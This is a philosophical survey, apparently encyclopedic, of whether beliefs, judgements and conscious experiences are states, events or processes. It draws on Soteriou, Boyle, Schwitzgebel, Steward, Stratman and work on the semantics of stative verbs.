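Nor is judging an open-ended activity like supposing. To suppose that the witness is truthful, one has to go on doing something, such as working out what would follow. The philosopher Michael Dummett remarked that after saying "Think of a number" one can ask "Have you done so yet?", but that the question would be a joke after "Suppose the witness is telling the truth". Judging requires no such continuing effort. Once a person has judged that something is so, the belief is in place and she can turn to other things. That leaves achievements, and Soteriou concludes that a judgement is an instantaneous change to a state of belief. (The verb "judge" also has a stative use, as in "She judges him to be honest", which reports a lasting opinion.)

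The explanation does not fit Ruth's case exactly. She had believed since Monday that her uncle was ill, so she could not have acquired the belief on Tuesday. Either she merely recalled the news in the shop, without judging anything, or some judgements reaffirm a belief the person already has. Reaffirming a belief seems just as momentary as judging for the first time, but we cannot explain this by saying that it starts a belief.

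### Judging and coming to believe

Many philosophers say that when a judgement yields a new belief, it causes that belief. Jenkins (2018), in *The Role of Judgment in Doxastic Agency*, objects that this misdescribes deliberation. A woman trying to work out whether a bridge is closed wants to know the answer. When she concludes that it is closed, she takes herself to have finished. On the causal view, she has only done something that should soon give her the belief she wanted.

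Jenkins proposes that the judging and the coming to believe are a single event under two descriptions. Similarly, getting married does not cause a couple to become married, because it is their becoming married. The event is still distinct from the state it begins, just as a wedding that is over in an afternoon is distinct from a marriage that may last fifty years.

Matthew Boyle argued with a dilemma that judging something cannot be the same event as coming to believe it. If the woman believes that the bridge is closed at the moment she judges that it is, then she already believes it, and the judging cannot be her coming to believe it. If she does not believe it at that moment, the judging can at best cause a later belief. Jenkins replies to the first half with the example of an employer who dismisses someone by saying "You're fired". The employee is jobless when the employer says this, but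 it does not follow that he was jobless beforehand. Likewise, even if the woman believes that the bridge is closed when she judges that it is, it does not follow that she believed it earlier, as the word "already" implies.

The other half of the dilemma is no stronger if judging is momentary. If the car that accelerates steadily from rest sets off at noon, its speed is zero at noon and it is moving at every later instant. It has no first instant of motion, yet it starts to move at noon, with no gap between the start and the motion. Similarly, at the instant the woman judges that the bridge is closed, she might not yet believe it, but she might believe it at every later instant. The judging would still be the start of her belief, with no interval in which it could cause the belief.

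Jenkins claims the identity only for judgements that yield beliefs. He accepts that a judgement yields no new belief when the person already has that belief, and he notes that many philosophers think a person can also judge something without coming to believe it.

### When judgement and belief come apart

Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* illustrates that kind of failure with three imagined people. One is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence. She sincerely judges that all races are equally intelligent and argues for it well. Yet on the first day of term the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when they make good comments than when other students do, and her bias affects her grading.

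Kaipeng has accepted the Stoics' arguments that death is not bad, but he trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he expects pain. Ben reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He immediately realises that he will have to take another route, but he drives towards the bridge the next morning and again the day after.

All three have made the relevant judgement, but it has not changed much of what they are disposed to do, feel and infer. Schwitzgebel treats believing as having a broad cluster of such dispositions, so he regards these people as in between believing and not believing. He compares them to a computer that is stable except after a print job. A simple answer about whether the computer is stable may be enough for a particular purpose, but an accurate description has to include when it crashes.

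Other philosophers have defended simpler answers about similar cases. The table applies them to Juliet and gives Schwitzgebel's main objection to each.

| View | What Juliet believes | Schwitzgebel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Belief goes with judgement | The races are equally intelligent | Habits can respond to evidence too, and judgements often fail to |
| Belief goes with spontaneous conduct | They are not equally intelligent | This leaves out what she concludes when she reflects |
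| Belief shifts with the situation | One thing in a debate, the other in class | It gives her no overall attitude when neither situation arises |
| She has both beliefs | Both | This is confusing without details of how she acts and reacts, and the details are enough by themselves |

The third view bears on temporal shape because it makes Juliet's belief start and stop as her situation changes. Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. We need to know what someone is doing now to say whether she is jogging, but not to say what she believes. Juliet can also have a biased reaction at the moment she sincerely judges that the races are equal. For example, she might undervalue a black student's essay on equality while agreeing with its conclusion.

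Schwitzgebel's own view allows some shifting. On that view, just after Ben reads the email, his dispositions may all fit the belief that the bridge is closed, so that he fully believes it for a short time before slipping back into an in-between condition. That condition is itself a state, since it has no phases and can last for weeks, including while he sleeps. The cases therefore make it harder to say whether someone has a particular belief, but not what kind of thing a belief is.

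How much the cases show depends partly on what we call "belief". Tamar Gendler reserves the word for attitudes that respond to evidence and uses "alief" for automatic and habitual responses, so on her view Juliet has egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs. Schwitzgebel admits that the dispute is in part terminological. He prefers the broader use on practical grounds, because people who equate their beliefs with their sincere judgements can too easily conclude that they are free of prejudice. His later work *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* also uses pragmatic criteria to choose between theories where the world does not divide neatly.

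On either use of the word, a judgement made on Monday does not establish that the person will reason and act accordingly on Tuesday. Ben's judgement was sincere and he had excellent evidence, but anyone who used it to predict his route would have been wrong. To find out whether he has the lasting condition, we have to look at what he does and infers on other occasions, especially when nobody has just reminded him.

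Inferring a judgement from a belief is also unsafe. Ruth believes that her uncle is less than ten feet tall, though she has presumably never judged that he is. And someone who has judged something once doesn't need to judge it again each time she relies on it.

Ben's case also separates belief from knowledge. His wife might reasonably say, "You know the bridge is closed." Schwitzgebel agrees that Ben knows it all along, even though Ben does not fully believe it. Following Ryle, Schwitzgebel takes knowledge to be a capacity and belief to be a tendency, and a person can have a capacity that he tends not to use. Most epistemologists hold that knowing something requires believing it, and they could reply that Ben forgets the closure each morning and so stops knowing it for a while.

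### Is believing an exercise of reason?

Boyle (2011), in *Active Belief*, argues that people control their beliefs mainly in holding them, not in doing things that form or alter them. He rejects the usual picture, in which judging is an event and belief is the state it leaves behind, so that people may seem to exercise reason only in judging. If someone asks Ruth on Friday why she believes that her uncle is ill, she should be able to give a reason, and she is answerable for believing it then. Boyle objects that on the usual picture she would be responsible for her belief only in the way that she is responsible for looking after her bicycle.

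Boyle's *‘Making up Your Mind’ and the Activity of Reason* accordingly describes a rational creature's beliefs as "acts of reason". In a sentence quoted in *Husserl on Epistemic Agency*, he calls believing something an "enduring act of holding it true". He takes belief to be a special kind of Aristotelian actuality. Like the others, it is complete at every moment, but it is an activity "in stasis" that involves no change. He therefore does not mean that Ruth is busy with her belief all week.

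Nicholas Koziolek replies that belief is not an activity (what Mourelatos calls a process). He grants that some activities involve no change, such as standing still with a glass of whisky in one's hand, but denies that belief is an activity even of this kind. We can say that something happened while a woman was holding the glass, but "while she was believing that it was Friday" is hardly intelligible. Koziolek thinks this is because believing, unlike an activity, has no temporal parts.

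The progressive is weak evidence here, as verbs of posture showed, and it is not obvious what phases there are in holding a glass still. Sleep is a better test. If a woman falls into a dreamless sleep while holding a glass, she may keep gripping it, but no longer as an exercise of reason, whereas she still believes that it is Friday. Boyle can answer that an enduring act need not be occurrent, so it can continue while she sleeps. But then, even if belief is an act, it doesn't follow that it fills time differently from a state.

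Koziolek thinks Boyle is nevertheless partly right, because "act of reason" can mean either a rational activity or the actualisation of a rational capacity, and an actualisation need not be an event. For example, a child has the capacity to learn French. When she has learnt it, that capacity is actualised in a second one, the capacity to speak French, which is in turn actualised when she speaks. Her capacity to speak French is therefore both an actualisation and a state that she is in even while silent or asleep.

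Belief could occupy the same middle position. Ruth actualises her general capacity to reason in believing that her uncle is ill. She actualises that belief in turn when she phones the hospital or infers that he will miss the party. On this view, belief is a static actualisation of reason, not merely an effect of earlier reasoning.

Boyle wanted more than this, because he wanted to explain how we can be directly responsible for what we believe. Koziolek sets out the difficulty as four claims that cannot all be true:

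- Belief is a state.
- We are directly responsible for our beliefs.
- We can be directly responsible for our beliefs only if they are exercises of our rational agency.
- No state is an exercise of agency.

Boyle rejects the first claim. Koziolek keeps it and is inclined to reject the second, holding that we are only indirectly responsible for our beliefs. The temporal-shape test supports the first claim but does not determine which of the other three to reject.

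David Hunter, who also defends the view that Juliet-like cases depend on conduct, agrees with Boyle that the believer has tended to disappear from philosophy of mind. He attributes this to a picture of beliefs as items inside a person that operate independently of her, and that she can inspect and adjust only from outside. He denies that classifying belief as a state is the cause. We can reject the picture of beliefs as inner items and still say that believing is a state a person is in.

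Hunter compares believing with owning. If Ruth owns twenty books, it makes no sense to ask how many ownings she has, or whether her owning of the atlas today is the same one as yesterday. She changes what she owns by buying books or giving them away, not by working on her ownings. Likewise, when she reconsiders whether her uncle is ill, she thinks about him, not about a state inside her.

The comparison extends to judging. In buying a book, Ruth makes it hers; the buying is not an event that later causes her to own it. Hunter says that in judging, she similarly makes up her mind. This is close to Jenkins's view, except that Hunter takes a judging to be the person's causing of her belief, and holds that causings are not events because they take no time. That last step seems unnecessary, since noticing a typo also takes no time and is an event.

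Ownership does show that a person can be answerable for a lasting condition. If Ruth keeps a library book for a year, the librarian can ask her to justify still having it, without having to identify a moment when she did something wrong. But Ruth could return the book whenever she liked, whereas she cannot stop believing at will that her uncle is ill. She can only reconsider whether he is ill. Hunter's comparison therefore does not explain the special control that people have over their beliefs.

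Jenkins locates that control in reasoning, which people do deliberately and which can partly consist in coming to believe something. His proposal explains how Ruth can make up her mind, but Boyle's question was also about beliefs she is not reconsidering. Suppose the hospital tells her on Wednesday that her uncle has recovered, and on Thursday she still believes he is ill. A critic can fault her for believing it on Thursday even if she made no judgement about him that day.

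## Conscious experience: state, process or both?

A belief can last all week even if nothing relevant happens in the believer's mind. But if Ruth has had a headache since two o'clock, she has been feeling something ever since, and "Her head is throbbing" is a good answer to "What's going on?" Yet "She has a headache" also resembles a report of a state, because it describes how she is now, not a habit. The progressive doesn't show whether a headache is a state or a process, since "Her head aches" and "Her head is aching" describe much the same condition at the same time.

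O'Shaughnessy concluded that experience is never a state. Soteriou thinks it involves states of an unusual kind, and Steward replies that ordinary states are enough.

### O'Shaughnessy on the stream of consciousness

William James compared consciousness to a stream. In *Consciousness and the World* (2000), O'Shaughnessy took this to mean that experience has to be in flux, and is "constantly renewed" even when its content stays the same. He thought this set experience apart from beliefs, which can change but don't have to.

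If Ruth stares at a vase for five minutes and nothing in the scene moves, more of her staring still takes place at each moment, whereas nothing needs to happen for her to go on knowing that 9 and 5 make 14. O'Shaughnessy imagined someone in suspended animation at absolute zero, whose mind has stopped completely. He thought this person could still know the sum but could not be having any experiences.

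O'Shaughnessy also held that experience, unlike some other processes, does not consist of changes in states. We can describe a ball's roll as a series of shorter rolls or as the ball being in one place after another. Likewise, forgetting an address can be a gradual change in a state of knowing. He asked how a change in a state could be an experience if no state is one.

The rolling ball suggests an answer. A ball can move by being at successive places, even though being at any one place is not moving. So a change in states might be an experience even if no single state is. The vase is a better example for O'Shaughnessy, because nothing about how it looks to Ruth changes, and there is no obvious change of state that could make up her experience.

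Sanhueza Rodríguez (2016), in *A Processive View of Perceptual Experience*, argues that none of this shows that experiences must be processes. He thinks the frozen mind shows only that experience is dynamic in some way. Experience may depend on processes without being one, just as a spinning top's being upright is a state that depends on its spinning.

O'Shaughnessy also appealed to language. "He touches the wall" can report either making contact or being in contact, but he thought that "He hears the sound" always reports an event. Sanhueza Rodríguez replies that "I see the star" can report either spotting a star or having it in view for a while. He takes the example from Vendler, who imagined a sailor looking out into the dark and, after a time, saying that he sees a star. Asked what has happened, the sailor says that the cloud has gone. Asked what else happened, he says "Nothing else."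 Vendler accepted that many things had happened in the world and in the sailor, but denied that the seeing was one of them. Hearing a ten-second sound may take ten seconds, but a state can last that long too.

### Watching and seeing

The example may appeal partly because staring at a vase is something Ruth does. Crowther distinguishes activities such as watching and looking from the state of being visually aware of something. Only the activities normally answer the question "What are you doing?" Crowther's *Watching, sight, and the temporal shape of perceptual activity* (2009) describes watching an object as an activity with a distinctive role in acquiring knowledge.

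Suppose Ruth watches an ant carrying a dead fly home, but the phone rings and she looks away when the ant is halfway there. She has watched the ant carrying a fly, but she has not watched it carry the fly home. She also saw the ant throughout this time, and seeing the ant is a state with no halfway point.

The ant's journey has earlier and later phases, and Ruth's watching has matching phases in the same order. But *Verbs, Times and Objects* shows that perception does not always have the temporal shape of its object. Someone can look at the colour of some flowers, which is an activity directed at a state. Someone on a hill above an amphitheatre can have a performance of *Carmen* in view, which is a state directed at an event. Watching a cat goes on phase by phase, even though the cat has no earlier and later phases, since the whole cat is there the entire time. So we cannot infer that hearing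 a sound unfolds over time just because the sound does.

During her five minutes with the vase, Ruth was therefore staring at it, which is an activity, and arguably also had it in view, which is a state. If only the staring was renewed, the example does not show that her visual experience was a process. O'Shaughnessy could reply that the vase's looking a certain way to her was renewed too, and that this would have happened even if her eyes had just happened to rest on it. Headaches do not raise this problem because having one is not something a person does.

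### Soteriou's interdependence thesis

Soteriou agrees with O'Shaughnessy that events or processes must occur whenever someone has a conscious experience. But he thinks we must also refer to states to say what the experience is like for the person having it.

Ruth is in the state of having a headache from two to five. She can be in that state only while a sensation is occurring that seems to her to be in her head, so the state depends on the sensation. But unlike the noise of a drill, which we might describe without mentioning a listener, the sensation can't be described without mentioning Ruth, because a sensation consists in things seeming a certain way to someone. To say what kind of sensation it is, we have to say what state Ruth is in, for example that she has a headache.

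This is Soteriou's interdependence thesis, on which a conscious state and the event or process that sustains it must each be specified by reference to the other. He applies it to sensory experience in general. Not every state that requires an event is related to it in this way. A pain needs someone to feel it, but *Content and the Stream of Consciousness* points out that a ball can roll without anyone being aware of it, even though nobody can be aware of it rolling unless it rolls.

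The thesis also applies to vision. "It seems to Ruth that there is a table in front of her" reports a state, since "It is seeming to Ruth" is odd. But the sentence could be true because she sees the table, hears someone pushing it, or has been told about it. To identify her state as visual, we have to mention the ongoing process of seeing.

Soteriou uses this to explain two intuitions that appear to conflict. A list of everything that an experience represents seems to leave out what the experience is like. Yet when we ask someone what her experience is like, she describes the table she sees. On his view, the list leaves out the process, but we can describe that process only by saying how things seem to the person undergoing it. The explanation is circular, which he regards as an advantage because the circularity accounts for both intuitions.

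### The vanishing coin and the sliding coin

The perception of change poses a difficulty for the thesis. Soteriou considers two cases, which we can illustrate with a coin on a table. In the first, Ruth is looking at the coin when it vanishes at noon.

1. Before noon she sees the table with the coin on it, and after noon she sees the table without it. Neither is seeing the coin vanish.
2. At no instant does she see the table both with and without the coin.
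3. So she can see the coin vanish only over a period that includes noon.
4. Suppose that someone is in a state over a period because she is in it at each instant of the period.
5. Then Ruth is never in a state of seeing the coin vanish, because there is no instant at which she is in it.

But she did see it vanish, so something has gone wrong.

In the second case, the coin slides through positions L1 to L10, reaching them at times t1 to t10. Ruth's experience of the slide, unlike a memory of one, seems to her to happen at the same time as the slide. At t4 she is therefore aware of what the coin is doing around L4, not of the whole slide. But if her awareness of the whole slide is a state that she is in over the period because she is in it at each instant, then she must be aware of the whole slide at t1, before the coin has left L1.

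If Ruth were instead in ten states in turn, one for each position, she would have to infer that the coin had moved rather than simply see it moving. People make this kind of inference when they look at the hour hand of a clock and look again later. Her experience would also be nothing more than a series of changes in states, a view that Soteriou, like O'Shaughnessy, rejects.

He solves this by rejecting the fourth step for conscious states, although he accepts it for belief. Ruth is in the state of seeing the coin slide because a process that takes time is going on. She is in that state at t4 only because t4 belongs to a longer period during which she sees the coin slide.

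*Content and the Stream of Consciousness* explains that her state at an instant therefore depends on which period we have in mind. At t4 she is aware of the coin moving if we are considering the whole slide, but of the coin at L4 if we are considering a tiny part of it.

Soteriou concludes that such states are not homogeneous down to instants, and he calls them "occurrent". He thinks it is misleading to say that they "continue to obtain" throughout a period, because they depend on events that take time to occur.

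### Steward's reply

Steward also rejects the fourth step, but she thinks it fails for many states, probably including belief, so its failure does not identify a special class of conscious states. She denies that any state is occurrent, because whatever occurs either has successive phases or happens at an instant.

Her main objection is that a state need not share the temporal shape of what sustains it. Suppose a liquid stays at 85 degrees Celsius for ten minutes. Its molecules move and collide the whole time, and without their motion it would not be at that temperature. But its being at 85 degrees does not unfold, because it stays constant while the molecules move. Soteriou himself uses temperature as an example of a state that depends on events. The example also helps with the frozen mind. If the molecules stopped moving, the liquid would no longer be at 85 degrees, but that does not make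 its being at 85 degrees a process.

The comparison is imperfect because people could measure temperature long before they knew that it depended on molecules, whereas nobody could understand what a headache is without knowing that it involves a sensation. Steward addresses this difference with another example. If Arthur is reading, he is in the state of being engaged in reading. We know without scientific investigation that he can be in this state only while a process of reading is going on. Yet he is in it at every instant from when he starts until he stops, including instants at which he could not take in a single letter.

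She describes Ruth's experience in the same way. From t1 to t10, Ruth is in the state of being engaged in watching the coin slide from L1 to L10. At t4 she is in this state without having the whole slide in view, just as Tom was working out a proof before he had finished it. From just before noon until just after, she is engaged in watching the coin vanish.

This works better for the slide, which is already under way at t4, than for the vanishing. If a coin vanishes at noon without warning, no vanishing is under way just before noon, so it is hard to see how Ruth could already be watching one. It seems better to say that she was watching the table the whole time and saw the coin vanish at noon. This describes an activity and a momentary event, but leaves open which state, if any, captures how the vanishing looked to her.

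Another difficulty is that we can be engaged in watching something without seeing it. Steward accepts that someone who looks away for a moment may still be in the process of watching, just as someone who answers the phone can still be making a cake. So Ruth could be engaged in watching the slide at t6 even though she was glancing at the door. Soteriou needs a state that characterises how things look to her at the time, and being engaged in watching does not do this. But a stricter description, such as "having the coin's movement in view", rules out the glance at the door and still describes an ordinary state.

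Steward's criticism leaves intact the interdependence thesis, as she intended, and also Soteriou's claim that we cannot explain what someone perceives over a period by adding up what she perceives at each instant. But it removes the need for a new category. Soteriou could still call a state "occurrent" if he meant only that it depends on something that occurs, but then he and Steward would disagree mainly about the word.

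We can therefore accept both classifications of Ruth's headache. Having the headache is a state, and the sensation that sustains it is something that occurs. O'Shaughnessy was right that she could have a headache only while something was happening in her mind, but having one can still be a state.

### Does mental content need events?

Many mental items are about something, as Ruth's belief is about her uncle. Philosophers call this feature intentionality. According to the phenomenal intentionality theory, intentionality comes from consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* describes the theory as the view that conscious states constitute some intentional states, and that the rest are related to conscious states in some important way. Supporters usually describe experiences as states with phenomenal properties, which concern what it is like to have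 the experience.

Stratman (2024), in *Phenomenal Intentionality and the Temporal Shape of Experience*, argues that the theory needs events instead:

1. If experiences are states with phenomenal properties, then what it is like to have them lacks a temporal shape.
2. But what it is like to have an experience typically does have such a shape.
3. So experiences are not states of this kind.

Stratman's *Rethinking Phenomenal Intentionality* (2022) uses "temporal shape" in a narrow sense, in which only dynamic things with successive parts have one. States therefore have no temporal shape, although in the wider sense a state that obtains without phases does have one. Stratman's example is the Empire State Building, which is 1,454 feet tall. If someone removed its antenna, the building would lose that height and acquire another, but the property of being 1,454 feet tall would not have changed.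 By contrast, hearing a song for the first time develops as the song goes on.

The word "typically" in the second premise weakens the argument. If only typical experiences have a temporal shape in his sense, it follows only that typical experiences are not states, and an unchanging experience might still be one. Stratman's *Analytic Phenomenology and the Inseparatism Thesis* (2023) considers someone who looks at a motionless red apple for several minutes. He appeals to O'Shaughnessy's idea that each moment of the experience flows into the next, and thinks people can notice this by introspection, though it may not be obvious. Anyone unconvinced by the vase example has little reason to find this one more convincing.

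He also discusses Jaegwon Kim's account of events, on which an event is a thing's having a property at a time. If Kim is right, Ruth's having a headache from two to five is an event, and so is her knowing her sister's number during those hours. This seems to remove the contrast between states and events, but we still need to explain how the headache differs from the knowledge.

The interdependence thesis suggests a better reply. A supporter of the theory can say that Ruth's experience of the sliding coin involves a process, and that while the process goes on, she is in a state in which it looks to her as though the coin is sliding. The process accounts for the flow of her experience, and the state has the content. If this is possible, Stratman's argument shows at most that the theory needs events or processes as well as states.

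Stratman proposes that what an experience is like and what it is about are both parts of a single mental event. Beliefs are a difficult case for any view of this kind. While Ruth is in a dreamless sleep, for example, she has no experiences, but her belief is still about her uncle. Stratman thinks his version deals with unconscious thought better than its rivals, but he has to explain how a belief can keep its content for years when the conscious events that are supposed to explain that content last only minutes.

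## What a result shows about causes and inner items

The tests classify Ruth's belief that her uncle is ill as a state because it lasts without phases and continues while she sleeps. This result does not show that her head contains a lasting item, the belief, which made her phone the hospital. To conclude that, one would also have to assume that a difference between sentences reflects a difference in Ruth, that being in a state means containing an item, and that such an item can be a cause, none of which the tests establish.

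### From grammar to the world

The logician Anthony Galton drew one of the clearest grammatical distinctions between states and events, but he denied that the distinction is part of what happens in the world. "Jane was swimming" and "Jane had a swim" can report the same half-hour in the water. For Galton, the first presents it as a state of affairs and the second as an event. (Mourelatos would say the first reports a process.) If belief is similar, calling it a state describes our language, and a better language might classify minds differently.

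Marcus, in *Why There Are No Token States*, replies that talk of one "objective situation" behind both sentences is empty until someone explains what such situations are, such as whether they have parts in time and how we tell one from another. This is a fair demand, but it does not show that our present categories are right, since they could be wrong even if we cannot describe an alternative.

Belief allows a better reply. Galton's example depends on two sentences that report the same thing, and "Ruth believed that her uncle was ill" has no such counterpart. "Ruth came to believe it" reports something that was over on Monday evening, and "It crossed her mind" reports something that happened in the shop. At three o'clock on Tuesday morning she believed it, although she was not then coming to believe it, nor was it crossing her mind. The sentences therefore differ in what must be true of Ruth,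 not just in how they present her.

The grammar of a sentence can correctly indicate a temporal shape but misidentify what has it. "The sun was setting at eight" passes the tests for a process, and a process was under way at eight, but it was the Earth turning. This suggests that the tests show at which times a sentence is true and whether what it reports has phases. Whatever makes it true that Ruth believes her uncle is ill must therefore be in place while she sleeps and while she thinks about chairs. The tests do not show whether that is a trace in her brain, a set of dispositions or a relation to the world outside her. They probably detect more than a habit of English, since speakers of Japanese and French can draw much the same contrasts.

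### Do stative sentences refer to anything that obtains?

Linguists have a more technical version of this dispute. Davidson proposed in 1967 that "Sandy kissed Kim" contains a hidden reference to an event. This explains why "Sandy kissed Kim gently in the garden" entails the shorter sentence. "Gently" and "in the garden" each describe the event, so the sentence stays true if we drop either or both. Linguists dispute whether "Sandy liked Kim" contains a hidden reference to a state in the same way. They use "eventuality" to cover both events and states.

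Many of them assume that it does. Elliott (2017), for example, treats all verbs, including "believe", as describing eventualities, and treats the "that" clause as specifying the eventuality's content. Katz, in *A Semantic Account of the Stative Adverb Gap*, argues that stative verbs have no hidden eventuality. In simplified form, he analyses the two sentences like this:

- Sandy kissed Kim: there was an event e, and e was a kissing of Kim by Sandy.
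- Sandy liked Kim: there was a past time t, and Sandy liked Kim at t.

Katz's main evidence is that many adverbs, such as "quickly", go with event verbs but not with stative ones, while hardly any do the reverse. If states and events were two kinds of eventuality, we would expect some adverbs to suit only states, just as "tall" suits mountains but not thoughts and "confused" suits thoughts but not mountains. On Katz's analysis, an adverb that fits a stative verb must describe a time. Event sentences concern times too, so the same adverb should be able to combine with them. "Still" and "no longer" appear only in stative sentences, but Katz answers that they describe times and don't suit completed events because they require a condition that holds throughout a period.

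He also points out that "Peter saw Sue leave" is good English but "Peter saw Sue wear a coat" is not, although anyone can see a person wearing a coat. This makes sense if "leave" supplies an event for Peter to see and "wear a coat" does not.

The sentence "Lisa firmly believed that he was innocent" is a problem for Katz, because the firmness seems to belong to a state of believing. He suggests that such adverbs measure degree or form a fixed phrase with the verb, but admits that he does not find this wholly satisfying. Hegarty's *Two Types of Belief Report* (2011) adds a case that is harder to explain as a matter of degree. A man with humble manners may arrogantly believe that he is the greatest novelist alive. The arrogance lies in his having this belief, so it is not enough that he is arrogant and also has it.

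On the other side, to explain words such as "might", Hacquard assumes in *Speaker-Oriented vs. Subject-Oriented Modals* that attitude verbs introduce events. In "Every contestant thought he might be the winner", "might" concerns what each contestant knew when he had the thought, not what the speaker knows now. Hacquard argues that "might" depends on the nearest event, here the contestant's thinking, and that an event supplies both a person and a time. This would explain why we cannot freely combine one person's knowledge with another person's time.

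But the explanation does not require thinking to be an event in Vendler's sense, because a person's lasting state would also supply a person and a time. Hacquard also notes an earlier proposal in which attitude verbs supply a person, a time and a possible world directly. Her examples therefore support the assumption only to the extent that her theory as a whole explains more than that proposal does.

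Hegarty takes a position between the two. Someone can reply to "Alex believes that Mary murdered Bill" with "That began last March" or "The pathologist's report will put a stop to that", but "That began last March" is a distinctly odd reply to "Mary owns the car". He concludes that in some belief reports we attribute a state that can begin, end and have effects, while in others we specify only which possibilities fit what the person believes.

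The evidence from "that" is not conclusive. If someone says a boy's socks are on the floor and his mother will put a stop to that, Hegarty takes "that" to mean the boy's habit of leaving them there. Similarly, "that" might refer to Alex's accusations rather than his belief.

Some stative verbs may involve an eventuality while others do not. In *On the limits of the Davidsonian approach*, Maienborn argues that "sit", "stand" and "sleep" pass the tests for eventualities, such as whether one can perceive what the verb reports, but "know", "hate" and "resemble" fail them. For example, we can watch Ruth sleep, but not watch her know a phone number. Maienborn therefore distinguishes two kinds of state in *On Davidsonian and Kimian States* and classes only one of them with events.

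None of these results would show whether Ruth has an item in her head. Moltmann (2025), in *Events in Contemporary Semantics*, observes that linguists largely take events for granted while philosophers still argue about whether they are a basic category. A semantic theory needs states only to explain which sentences follow from which, and states need not be inside anyone for that purpose. If Katz is right, the sentence that reports Ruth's belief has one fewer variable, but she still really believes that her uncle is ill.

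### Steward against token states

Suppose Ruth crosses Station Road twice on Monday. The two crossings happen at different times, and both are distinct from Ruth. Philosophers call the crossings two tokens of one type, or kind. Many apply the same distinction to beliefs. On this view, if Ruth and her sister both believe their uncle is ill, each has her own token of the same type of belief.

Steward argues that there are no token states of this sort. She traces the idea to what she calls the network model of causation, on which particular items combine to produce every effect. If beliefs help to produce actions, the model implies that beliefs are among those items. Steward rejects the model and gives a different account of how states can figure in causal explanations.

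This removes a reason for accepting token states, but they might still exist, so Marcus also argues against them directly. We know what it would mean for someone to have different kidneys from the ones she was born with. But suppose Ruth has believed all week that her uncle is ill, and someone asks whether Friday's belief is the same one as Monday's or an exact replacement. Knowing what a belief is does not help us understand the question. According to Marcus, this is because to be in a state is to have a property, and a property such as being red or believing something gives us no rule for telling one instance from the next.

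Someone could reply that we can count how many times a jelly has been solid. Marcus answers that we do this by counting how many times it has set, and each setting is an event.

A belief can stay the same when its stored trace is replaced. Suppose that while Ruth sleeps, her brain copies the information about her uncle from one region to another and erases the original. Nobody would say that she woke up with a new belief. The example therefore helps Marcus, although the biology might seem to give the question about replacement a meaning.

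If Steward and Marcus are right, identifying each belief with a particular brain state is a mistake. Davidson had made this kind of identification attractive. He held that mental kinds do not reduce to physical kinds, that minds affect the world, and that all causation is physical, and these claims fit together if each particular mental item is also a physical item. This identification may still work for events, such as Ruth's noticing a typo, but if no particular item is her belief, there is nothing to identify with a state of her brain. Marcus still allows that what people believe may depend entirely on physical facts.

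The argument also affects a common picture of how minds work, which Owens (2014) illustrates in *A Defence of Dispositionalism* with a man who has an ice cream in front of him. In this picture, the man acquires a token belief that the ice cream is there. This belief interacts with his token beliefs that the day is hot and that ice cream melts quickly on hot days, and produces another token belief that this ice cream will soon melt. That belief and a token desire to eat the ice cream unmelted together make him eat fast.

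Owens points out that this is a bold claim about mental machinery, and that research could refute it. The philosopher Stephen Stich suggested that a mind might keep "two sets of books", one for speech and one for the rest of behaviour. In one experiment, researchers studied a patient whose brain hemispheres could no longer communicate. They showed a snowy scene to his right hemisphere and a chicken claw to his left. With his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, he chose a picture of a shovel. His left hemisphere, which controls speech, had no access to the snowy scene, and he explained his choice by saying that people use shovels to clean chicken coops.

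If a belief had to be a single inner item behind both speech and action, enough findings like this could suggest that nobody has beliefs, a view called eliminativism. Steward's criticism blocks that inference, because if beliefs were never such items, failing to find them would not show that nobody believes anything. Even so, if people's words and actions constantly failed to match, as Juliet's and Ben's sometimes do, few simple statements about what people believe would be true on any theory of belief.

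### How a state can explain an action

Without token beliefs, it may seem that what Ruth believes cannot affect what she does. The problem arises from three claims:

1. Only events are causes.
2. Beliefs are not events.
3. Beliefs causally explain actions.

These three claims conflict only if every causal explanation has to name a cause. Philosophers can therefore reject one of the claims or reject that assumption.

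The dissertation *Occurrent Belief* (1980) rejects the second claim. In its account of "occurrent believing", attending to something causes a person to encode information, which causes her to acquire a disposition. The whole sequence takes time, so it is an event and can be a cause.

But that event cannot explain everything that a belief explains. If Ruth's sister had told her at breakfast on Tuesday that the report was false, Monday's event would still have happened, but Ruth would not have phoned the hospital to ask how ill her uncle was. To explain the call, we need to know that she still believed the report on Tuesday.

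Ryle would have rejected the third claim, at least if "causally" means that a belief brings about an action in the way a stone breaks a glass. Brewer, in *Levels of Explanation and the Individuation of Events*, takes the more common view that explaining actions by beliefs and desires is causal. If a woman picks up a glass because she is thirsty and sees that it contains water, these facts about her help to cause what she does. One argument for this view is that people can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Ruth might believe that her uncle is ill but phone the hospital only to change an appointment of her own. Her belief would be a reason to phone, but it would not be why she phoned. It is hard to distinguish this from a case where she phones because of her belief without saying that the belief makes a difference only in the second case.

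Another option is to treat events as the triggers. Davidson accepted that states are not events, but pointed out that the onset of a state is an event, as is noticing something. Suppose Ruth notices at nine o'clock that the hospital's switchboard has opened, and she picks up the phone. The noticing triggers the call, and her belief about the uncle explains why it had that effect, just as a glass's brittleness explains why it breaks when a stone hits it. A neighbour who noticed the time at the same moment but knew nothing of the uncle would not have phoned.

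This answer keeps all three claims but drops the assumption that a causal explanation must name a cause. "Ruth phoned because she believed that her uncle was ill" joins two complete sentences, each stating a fact, and need not refer to an item called Ruth's belief. Marcus compares two explanations that look alike. In one, an exploding appendix ruptures a man's spleen, and the cause is a particular event. In the other, a woman's fair complexion leads to sunburn, but her complexion is not an extra item besides the woman, who burns because she is fair-skinned.

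Some philosophers go further and treat facts as causes, which means rejecting the first claim. Absences give this view some support. A plant may die because nobody watered it, and it is hard to identify an event that was the failure to water it. A follower of Davidson can reply that the absence explains the death but did not cause it, since facts have no location and cannot push anything. Much of this disagreement is about the word "cause". Both sides can agree that Ruth would not have phoned if she had not believed what she did, and that this is a fact about how the call came about, without treating her belief as an event or an inner item.

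### Hunter's picture of the believer

If believing is not having an inner item, we need another account of it. Hunter starts from knowledge in *The Nature of Believing*. Someone who knows a fact can act, think and feel in the light of it, which he compares to being at home among the facts. Since people can believe what is false, belief has to involve possibilities too. For Hunter, to believe something is to be in a position to act, think and feel in the light of a possibility that would make one right if it obtained.

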